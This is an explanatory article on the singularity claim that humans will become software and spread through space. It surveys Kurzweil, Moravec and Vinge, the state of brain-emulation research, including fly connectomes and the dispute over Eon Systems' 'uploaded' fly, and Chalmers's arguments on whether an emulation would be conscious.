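# Becoming software: the singularity claim that uploaded humans would soon expand through space

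## The claim and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life in unpredictable ways. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity" ahead, past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers have described the singularity in very different ways. Some expect people to turn themselves into software, escape most of the limits of biology, and then multiply and spread into space very fast.

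Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, is the best known of these writers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, came before him. The three agree on less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The wish to leave the body behind is older than their work. The New York Review of Books names the British crystallographer J.D. Bernal as a forerunner. Between the world wars, he imagined human brains in cylinders exchanging thoughts by wire.

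### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from the claim that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so technological progress compounds. A quantity that compounds grows exponentially, which means it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, includes a parable about a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of his lake. The pads double every few days. Seven doublings multiply them by 128, and he comes home a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish.

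Kurzweil made the stronger claim that the doubling time for computers was itself shrinking. By his count, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He thought biological intelligence was, for practical purposes, "at a standstill". He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second and predicted that machines would overtake that total before 2030.

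Kurzweil then describes scanning a person's brain to record where its neurons lie, how they connect and which chemicals they hold, and re-creating that pattern in a computer. He calls the pattern the person's "mind file". Today it dies with the body, but once people can store and restore it, he predicts, they will be able to keep backups and move to new machines. These "software-based humans" will live on the web and project physical or virtual bodies when they want them.

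Kurzweil wrote that once a species invents computing, its nonbiological intelligence needs only a couple of centuries to grow explosively, permeate the matter around it and start expanding outward through space at close to the speed of light. *The Web Within Us* (Kurzweil, 1999) had already given the delay as "a few centuries".

Kurzweil gives much less reasoning for this timing than for his claims about computers, and none of it involves rockets, probes or launch costs. He argues that an intelligence that has saturated its own neighbourhood "has no other way to continue to evolve" except outward, so expansion would come late, when local matter runs short. He expected the limits of matter and energy to stay out of reach during this century and to start to bind within a couple of centuries. Read literally, then, the 2001 essay points to a departure in the 2100s or 2200s. But elsewhere, in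 a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he says humanity will be ready "within this century" to fill the solar system with self-replicating intelligence.

In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs by what holds and processes information. In the first four, these are atoms and molecules, DNA, brains, and technology, which is the present stage. The fifth begins with the Singularity and merges the knowledge in human brains with the speed, capacity and easy sharing of machines. In the sixth, which he titles "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows. He insists that whatever spreads will still be human, since even its nonbiological forms will derive from human designs. On that definition, "humans expanding into space" includes much that others would call machines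 replacing humans.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his two best-known dates, 2029 and 2045. He expects AI to open the fifth epoch by 2029 by passing a demanding Turing test, with written conversation indistinguishable from a person's. He predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that by around 2045 this will have multiplied their minds millions of times over, which is what he now means by the Singularity. In an interview with Science Friday, he stood by 2045 and said the 2029 milestone would probably arrive early. He gives no date for the sixth epoch in his survey of the stages.

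Merging with the cloud is not quite the same as becoming software. Someone whose machine portion is a thousand times as large as the biological portion is mostly software, but still has a brain that ages and cannot be sent from Earth as a signal. The merger produces a software person only if that person can eventually do without the biological portion, which is a further claim.

Kurzweil also says that progress is on schedule, because a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is one doubling roughly every sixteen months, which is the figure he gives. Doubling every year over the same eighteen years would have produced a factor of about 260,000. So the doubling time has lengthened since 2001, when he said it was shrinking. This fits plain exponential growth, but it is evidence against the accelerating growth he used to calculate his 2001 dates for cheap brain-scale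 computing.

### Moravec: robots first, people if they choose

Moravec had covered much of this earlier, and more darkly, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In passages collected on organism.earth, he describes a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argues that machines will sooner or later maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture can then evolve without human bodies. In his account, humanity's natural heirs are robots that are not copies of human beings.

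Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, imagines a way for people who would rather not stay behind to join. A robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient, using its hand to scan the top few millimetres of the brain and write a program that models that layer. The patient presses a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, notices no difference, and agrees to make the switch permanent. The surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

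The benefits Moravec lists are now standard in this literature. The patient can turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, make copies, store a backup against accidents, and travel between planets as a laser message. Moravec also argues that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is very sensitive to radiation, and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second.

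A program like the surgeon's is usually called a whole brain emulation. It reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An uploaded person, or upload, is a person who exists as a running emulation, and the speed-up is how many times faster than a biological brain the emulation runs. Moravec writes "simulation", but the two words now have different meanings. A simulation models some aspect of a thing, often only its outward behaviour, while an emulation copies the inner workings in enough detail to reproduce the behaviour. One example of a simulation, described in Kurzweil's essay, is a program by the researcher Lloyd Watts that locates and identifies sounds using a general model of the human auditory system.

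The distinction affects estimates of the brain's computing power, which engineers measure in operations per second, the number of elementary steps carried out each second. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying some ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions per result. That makes about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to scale up to the whole brain and got 10 trillion, or 10^13. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16, which is 2,000 times Moravec's estimate.

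Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the same job as the tissue, while Kurzweil estimated the computation done by the tissue's own connections, which an emulation has to reproduce. The 2,000-fold gap between their estimates amounts to eleven doublings, or about fifteen years at sixteen months each. Kurzweil is right that errors of this size move the dates only modestly, provided the doubling continues.

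Moravec is more specific than Kurzweil about who leaves Earth. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, describes a mid-century Earth where robot companies do the work and are taxed to support everyone else. Anyone may improve their biology within broad human bounds. To go further, a person must give up legal standing as a human, including the right to live on Earth, in exchange for a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. These "ex-humans" join robot companies whose parent firms have failed, and from about 2100 both kinds grow, compete and spread. In this version, expansion starts before Earth has to be full, because dangerous growth is unwelcome there and sunlit vacuum suits machines but kills organic life. Those who leave include both transformed people and machines that were never human.

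### Vinge: a wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity by its cause, the creation of minds greater than human. He listed four ways it might happen, none of them uploading: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and thought the world might be unrecognisable a month or two later, or a day or two.

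Vinge called the period after the singularity the "Post-Human era". "Posthuman" now commonly means a descendant of humanity, biological or not, whose abilities go far beyond those of any present human. He feared that ordinary people might not survive such beings. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to "become their own successors", with kind treatment for those who stayed as they were. He mentioned space only in passing, when he remarked that science-fiction writers now had to treat even interplanetary empires as posthuman.

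He also doubted that speed alone would change very much. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. An upload that is much faster but not otherwise improved is superhuman only in this weak sense.

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about whether anyone can predict life after the singularity. Vinge thought it was a point where existing models fail, so that writers who tried to see past it met an opaque wall. If he is right, nobody can confidently forecast that posthumans will soon settle the solar system. Kurzweil answers that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. That seems fair for claims that rest on physics, such as the advantage of machines over protein in a vacuum, but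 it is much weaker support for claims about what posthumans will want.

### Biology as a bottleneck

All three writers treat the human body as holding humanity back. "Biological bottleneck" is shorthand for this idea, not Kurzweil's term. It means the stage at which every person depends on a slow-growing, mortal body on one planet, and it covers two separate complaints.

One argument for the claim is that biology slows growth. Raising a new adult takes about two decades, and money can't make that much quicker. Each person has roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons, each performing about 200 calculations per second, and learns everything slowly. Kurzweil points out that someone who knows French cannot download it into a friend, whereas a trained speech-recognition program can be copied to another computer in seconds.

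The other complaint is that biology threatens survival. Bodies die, and skills and memories die with them. Nearly everyone also lives on a single planet, so one large enough disaster could end everything. Moravec suggests making widely dispersed copies of each person and storing the knowledge built up by life on Earth in databanks spread through the universe.

Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. An upload that ran at ordinary speed and made no copies except a backup would escape death without speeding anything up. A billion fast uploads in data centres in Texas would grow the economy but still be on one planet. Even without uploads, a self-sufficient colony of ordinary humans on Mars would reduce the danger of living on only one planet.

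### The argument in four steps

The writings of Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge supply the parts of a single argument, although none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. People can become software. A scan can capture enough of a brain for a computer to run the person.
2. Software people escape most biological limits, among them ageing, a fixed speed of thought and dependence on one body.
3. Their numbers, output and research then grow very fast, because copying a program is quicker than raising a child and faster minds do research sooner.
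4. This growth soon carries them beyond Earth.

Moravec is clearest on becoming software and on leaving Earth. Kurzweil touches on every part of the claim, but most of his evidence is about the growth of computing. The economist Robin Hanson later gave the most detailed account of fast growth through copying, in which uploads form an economy.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubt accumulates. Someone who gave each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole chain about 41 percent. Earth's civilisation might still expand through space if a step failed. If brain scanning never works, for example, human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can, without being a copy of anyone's brain) might still grow fast and spread outward. That would be close to Moravec's default story, but it would make the claim about people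 false.

### How soon is "soon"?

"Soon after" can mean years, decades or centuries, and the sources use all three scales. Vinge gives the shortest times, days and months, but he is describing the arrival of the posthuman era, not a departure from Earth. Expansion within years would require mines, factories and launch vehicles to develop at something like that pace, and he gives no argument that they would.

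In 1994, Moravec expected robots of human ability in the 2030s and the spread of ex-humans and ex-companies from about 2100, some sixty years later. Kurzweil's "within this century" similarly allows at most 55 years after a singularity in 2045. His older estimates were in centuries, counted from the first programmable computers, which he dates to the Second World War. Two centuries from then is the 2140s, about a hundred years after his singularity, and "a few centuries" would be later still.

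The meaning of "expansion" also varies. If a machine in space is enough, expansion began before anyone was uploaded, because robot probes already cross the solar system. Filling the solar system is a far larger undertaking, and reaching other stars is larger still. The most distinctive version of the claim, and the most open to challenge, is that uploaded people would build self-sustaining, growing settlements off Earth within a few decades of the first successful upload.

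## Turning a human brain into software

Nobody has yet uploaded an animal of any kind, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Most researchers who work on the problem expect to preserve a brain, slice it, and image every slice. They would then trace the neurons through the images, work out how those neurons fire and change with experience, and run the resulting model with a body and an environment. Slicing destroys the brain, so they could not go back for anything the scan missed.

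*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, the hormones and non-neuronal cells that influence neurons, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. A simulation is much easier to make but isn't enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

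### Preserving and scanning the brain

One way to preserve a brain is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it cold, but the treated brain never works again. A 2015 experiment preserved the neural structure of rabbit and pig brains in fine detail, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, and in 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation recognised the team for doing this with a large mammal.

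Nectome, an American start-up, hopes to offer the procedure to people. The patient has to be alive when the chemicals go in. International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* quotes Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre comparing the experience to physician-assisted suicide. A customer would die long before anyone knew whether the later stages worked. If preservation fails, the brain's fine connections decay and no later technology can recover them.

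The established way to scan a brain is electron microscopy, which images slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Many of the structures that matter are 10 to 20 nanometres across, so researchers aim to record tissue as cubes 10 nanometres on a side. At two bytes per cube, one cubic millimetre takes up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres takes up an exabyte, or a thousand petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain, two to three thousand times the mouse figure. One program already compresses such images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, which would bring the human total to around 20 exabytes.

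Scanning time is harder to shrink. One American project is using two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same period would take 40 to 50 such machines. At that rate, a human brain would take about 100,000 machines.

Expansion microscopy may turn out cheaper. Light microscopes cannot normally separate things closer together than about 200 nanometres, so researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies, which swells and enlarges the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex about 16 times and reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Imaging about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope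 would need nine months for a cubic millimetre, and a human brain would take about a million microscope-years. Other light microscopes are far faster and cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, but their images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. The price of a human scan depends heavily on whether engineers can combine that speed with the finer resolution.

Expansion also helps researchers identify molecules. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shape of a connection but little about its chemistry, such as which receptors it carries. Researchers can wash expanded tissue with dyes that mark particular proteins. These molecules affect how strongly one neuron drives another, so a model built from a scan that missed them would have the correct connections but not their correct strengths.

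### Tracing the neurons

Software follows each neuron from image to image, but it sometimes breaks a neuron into pieces, which cuts off some of its connections, or fuses two neurons into one. People then check the results. Schons reports that a fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion.

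Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that learned from thousands of verified neurons which shapes are plausible. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing the Wellcome estimate by 80 gives roughly $90 million to $260 million, about as much as the imaging would cost. E11 Bio, a non-profit, instead makes neurons easier to tell apart by getting each one to produce its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match distant fragments of the same cell. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, these labels made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

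The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a finished connectome, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of a male's entire central nervous system. It covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is about half an hour of work per neuron, roughly the same as for the 2024 map.

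Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly map, says in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that a team of 50 mapped the fly's brain and that he hopes a team the same size will be enough for a mouse. Hiring people in proportion to the number of neurons would cost too much. Januszewski and Jain (2026), whose Google group did the automatic tracing, write in *A connectomics milestone* that verifying and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human effort and that modelling a human brain remains out of reach.

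Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and people have checked the reconstructions of only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

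### From wiring to activity

A connectome is like a circuit diagram with no values written on the parts. It shows which neurons connect, but not how easily each one fires or how much effect each connection has. If modellers get these values wrong, the model may still run, but its activity won't match the original brain's.

The best evidence that wiring can go a long way comes from Philip Shiu and colleagues, who built a model of the whole fly brain from the FlyWire map in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks the total away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Modellers know this as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The strength of the connection from neuron A to neuron B is

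strength = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from A to B) × W

where the sign shows whether A excites or inhibits B, a synapse is a single point of contact, and W is one constant for the entire brain. W was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing taste neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 percent of its maximum.

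They then compared the model with living flies, recording neurons and silencing or switching on particular cells to see what the fly did. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent held up, which is striking for a model with one fitted number. But the predictions cover feeding and antenna grooming, whose circuits biologists had already studied closely. The model's neurons are silent until something drives them, so most of the simulated brain did nothing during the tests. The model also leaves out nearly all the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. The 91 percent figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

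Progress on the worm *C. elegans* is much less encouraging. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm. OpenWorm, an open project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but the simulated body sends no signals back to the nervous system. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that uses 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, includes that feedback, but so far it only zigzags towards an attractive chemical.

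The worm is hard to emulate partly because its neurons are hard to record. The best recordings capture about half of them when researchers hold the worm still, and under a third when it crawls, because it bends and swings its head too much for software to follow. Schons answers critics who treat the worm as proof that emulation will fail by pointing out that a small animal can be harder to measure than a large one.

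That answer seems right but incomplete, because the wiring diagram also leaves out some of the worm's signalling. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. The worm may be an extreme case, since it relies unusually heavily on such signalling, and nobody knows how much of the problem carries over to mammals.

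Researchers can train a neural network to predict a worm's activity from past recordings, without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained one on data from 284 worms, and it could forecast up to about 20 seconds ahead. If their scaling trend holds, forecasting about two minutes ahead would take data from about 8,400 worms.

The most useful data would link wiring to activity in the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Google has released a preliminary version of the dataset. If modellers can use such data to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, they may be able to infer the activity of brains too large to record.

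### Why learning is harder than firing

Neurons fire within thousandths of a second, and a physiologist can study this by placing a fine glass electrode on one cell and sending it known signals. Learning mostly changes the connections between neurons. Some connections strengthen or weaken for seconds, others for hours or years, and neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks.

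Nobody can watch this happen across a whole brain. To see every connection clearly, researchers have to kill the animal and slice its brain, so they get only one snapshot. Methods that keep the animal alive mostly track electrical activity, usually for minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found that recordings in every species they studied were at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. The changes also depend on things that a wiring diagram doesn't show, such as hormones, sleep and the proteins each cell is making.

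Errors in learning rules probably do more lasting damage too. A slightly wrong firing rule makes the model send slightly wrong signals, but fresh input from the senses may bring the network back on course. With a slightly wrong learning rule, the connections between neurons change incorrectly, and later errors build on those changes. An emulation with good firing rules but no learning rules might talk sensibly for a few minutes and remember none of it. One with bad learning rules might start out as a good copy and become a noticeably different person within months.

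A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the map with other data to explain how one circuit learns to predict what the fish will sense. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. It covers only one circuit in one fish, but it suggests that a static map can help uncover learning rules.

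### A virtual fly and the word "upload"

A finished brain model still needs a body and an environment. Without them it gets no sensible input, and nobody can compare its behaviour with the original's. But a body that is too capable can hide faults in the brain model, which was the main complaint about the best-known attempt so far.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a simulated fly walking around a sandpit, grooming itself and eating, shown beside an animated brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent behavioural accuracy.

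Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the simulated fly touches sugar or collects dust on its antennae, the software switches on the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left", "groom" or "feed". Existing controllers for these actions move the body, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

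The brain model chooses among a few behaviors, and the simulated body carries them out. Preserving Hope points out that a simple script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in balance and gait could look like a fly even if random signals were driving it. The glowing brain in the video mostly displayed a separate model of the fly's visual system, which by Eon's account had little influence on what the fly did. The 91 percent appears to be Shiu's score for the brain model's predictions, which doesn't measure how closely the simulated fly behaves like a real one.

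Eon acknowledged most of these limits. Andregg's announcement said that nobody had scanned the body and that the fly could not form long-term memories. Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "upload", because it implies that a particular animal now exists in a new medium and would do whatever the original would have done, even in untested situations. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check inside the model, for example, whether the neurons that act as a fly's internal compass behave as they do in life, and whether the model carries one individual's memories.

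Andregg replied that there are levels of uploading. Preserving Hope answered that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. The critics have the better case, because becoming software requires a copy that is faithful to one individual, and a brain model that selects ready-made actions is weak evidence that such a copy is near.

Newer maps would allow a fairer test. Eon's fly had no ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Both the male map of September 2026 and a map that researchers at Harvard and Princeton published in June include the cord. The June team found that local circuits in the relevant parts of the body control many of the fly's behaviours, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. Researchers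 could use either map to build a model and try to drive its legs from the fly's own wiring, without borrowed controllers.

### Running a model the size of a human brain

In 2024 Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which works out to about ten hours of computing. At that speed, simulating one day would take four months.

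The simulation had as many neurons as a human brain but did not reproduce the brain's detail. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that computers can handle the scale, but it is not a step towards copying anyone.

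The slowness came mostly from communication. Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to look up its connections and update the cells they reach, many of which are stored on other chips. The cables between chips can carry only a limited amount of data, so the processors spend much of their time waiting.

Schons estimates that running a human brain in real time with the simplest type of model neuron would take about 10^19 operations per second, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 20,000 GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, mainly to store its connections. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is within Schons's range. Spread across 20,000 GPUs, Schons's memory estimate comes to 50 to 150 gigabytes each, about what current chips can hold.

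The number of operations is much less certain. The same mouse estimates give 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second per neuron, which would mean 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. Schons's figure is about 30 to 400 times higher, although human neurons may well need more operations than mouse neurons. The low end of the mouse-based range is close to the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil calculated in 2001.

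So hardware is no longer the main obstacle, at least for simple model neurons. Memory is a bigger constraint than calculation. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, one of the newest GPUs could do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip holds 288 gigabytes. Storing the model alone would take four to seven chips, which would have to exchange data quickly enough to keep up. More realistic neurons, with several compartments each or with working learning rules, would raise all these requirements.

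### Cost, dates and whose brain it would be

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary published with the full report, estimates that a small animal's brain, with under a million neurons, could be emulated within the decade for somewhat over $100 million. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, said in May 2026 that zebrafish and fruit fly emulations could take three to eight years and a human one probably a few decades. One of its investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the report, so the two forecasts are not independent.

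Schons suggests that if a small brain is emulated successfully first, a convincing mouse emulation might be possible in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. These are rough guesses. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the human date anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century.

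The human figure also assumes that scanning gets much cheaper. Schons extrapolates that, at today's equipment prices, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Costs have already fallen a long way, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

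According to the summary, the main barrier is data, more than hardware or algorithms. Ideally, researchers would record every neuron in a brain about 200 times a second, which for a human means 17 trillion measurements per second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to the summary. If that continued, recordings would cover a mouse brain in about 40 years and a human brain in about 85. Progress may stop earlier because light scatters in brain tissue, and microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Schons's dates therefore depend on inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative and underexplored.

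This is also why the first human emulation would probably be generic. No single brain can supply enough data, so modellers would combine recordings and scans from many people and give each type of cell typical values. The result might think in a recognisably human way but would not have any individual's memories. Schons expects this, and treats transferring a particular person's identity as a further, more speculative step.

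Averaging brains together would erase differences between individuals. Even in worms of the same sex and age, 40 to 50 percent of the connections can differ between animals. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that about 0.5 percent of the fly's neurons have developmental wiring defects. The researchers suspect something similar in humans contributes to individuality.

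A generic emulation would not be an upload by the definition used here, but building one would be a large part of the work, since the rules for how cell types fire and learn might apply to everyone. Uploading a particular person would then require a complete scan of that person's brain, detailed enough to show the strength of each connection. At present prices such a scan would cost tens of billions of dollars, so for the foreseeable future only a few people could become software, if anyone could.

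### Kurzweil's other routes

Kurzweil thought a living brain could be uploaded too. In his 2001 essay he imagined billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries, recording the neurons from close range and sending out the data wirelessly. He expected the technology to be practical by 2030.

This would let the person survive and let the robots return to the same connections day after day, as the study of learning requires. But nothing close to it exists. The usual electrode implants record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time and damage some tissue when inserted. Even for a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron at once, with the speculative exception of "neural dust", tiny wireless sensors scattered through the brain.

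Methods that leave the brain untouched are much coarser. Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which began in November 2026, will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The main method, functional MRI, measures blood flow and oxygen but cannot pick out single neurons. Stanford calls its goal a "digital twin" of the human brain, but even if the project succeeds, the twin will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

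The other route is gradual replacement, as in Moravec's story of the robot surgeon. Its one advantage over slicing a preserved brain is that an awake patient might notice an error while it could still be corrected. Whether the person who emerges is the same person as the patient is a separate question.

To replace a brain layer by layer, the surgeon would still need a working model of each layer, including its learning rules, and a connection to every neighbouring neuron that could keep up with living tissue. No one can yet build either. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists augmenting living brains among the approaches technologists are exploring, but adding a device to a brain is far easier than replacing part of the brain with a computer. Today's implants record from thousands of cells at most, while a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000.

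## Whether the software would be a person, and the same person

Suppose engineers overcame all these obstacles and started a faithful emulation of one woman's brain. It would talk as she did, remember her childhood and be able to do her job. Nobody would yet know whether it had any experiences, or whether it was the woman whose brain they had sliced up. *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), treats these as separate questions, because an emulation could have experiences and still be a new person.

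The question about experience is whether the emulation would be conscious, in the basic sense that there is something it is like to be the emulation, for instance if pain hurts it or coffee tastes of something to it. Asking the emulation wouldn't help, because a good copy of a person who said she was conscious would also say so, whether or not it was conscious.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

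Most people who expect uploads to be conscious are functionalists. They hold that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Computational functionalists add that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. This stronger claim must be true for an upload to be conscious on an ordinary computer.

The best-known argument for functionalism is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. A brain and a silicon machine could in principle have the same functional organisation. Chalmers assumes that the silicon machine would experience nothing, and then sets out to refute that assumption.

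He then imagines a series of cases that lead from the brain to the machine. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny sensors turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, the chip calculates what the neuron would have done, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. In the next case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly. In later cases, chips replace more neurons until none remain. Every chip does what its neuron would have done, so the person behaves the same way throughout.

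There is full experience at one end of the series and, by assumption, none at the other, so it must be lost somewhere in between. If it vanishes all at once when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron, then swapping that neuron in and out would make the patient's whole field of vision blink on and off while the patient went on describing the view. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like this. The surgeon could also replace the critical neuron a few molecules at a time, which would raise the same puzzle on a smaller scale.

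Otherwise experience fades. Chalmers imagines a patient halfway along the series, Joe, who is at a noisy basketball game with a headache. Joe says that the players' shirts are bright red and yellow, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. He says his headache is throbbing but feels a faint twinge. Joe is awake, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Some people with brain damage also make large mistakes about their own experience, but their thinking is impaired.

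Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes experience would persist throughout and the all-silicon brain would be conscious. He calls this an argument from plausibility, not a proof. A companion argument, about "dancing" experiences, is meant to show that the silicon brain would also have the same kinds of experience as the original. If silicon produced an experience of blue where neurons produced one of red, switching control back and forth between them would make the colours flip without the person noticing.

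The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the chips went in, and the patient need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This position is consistent, but Chalmers's argument shows that anyone who denies functionalism in this way has to believe that Joe is possible, which Block accepts.

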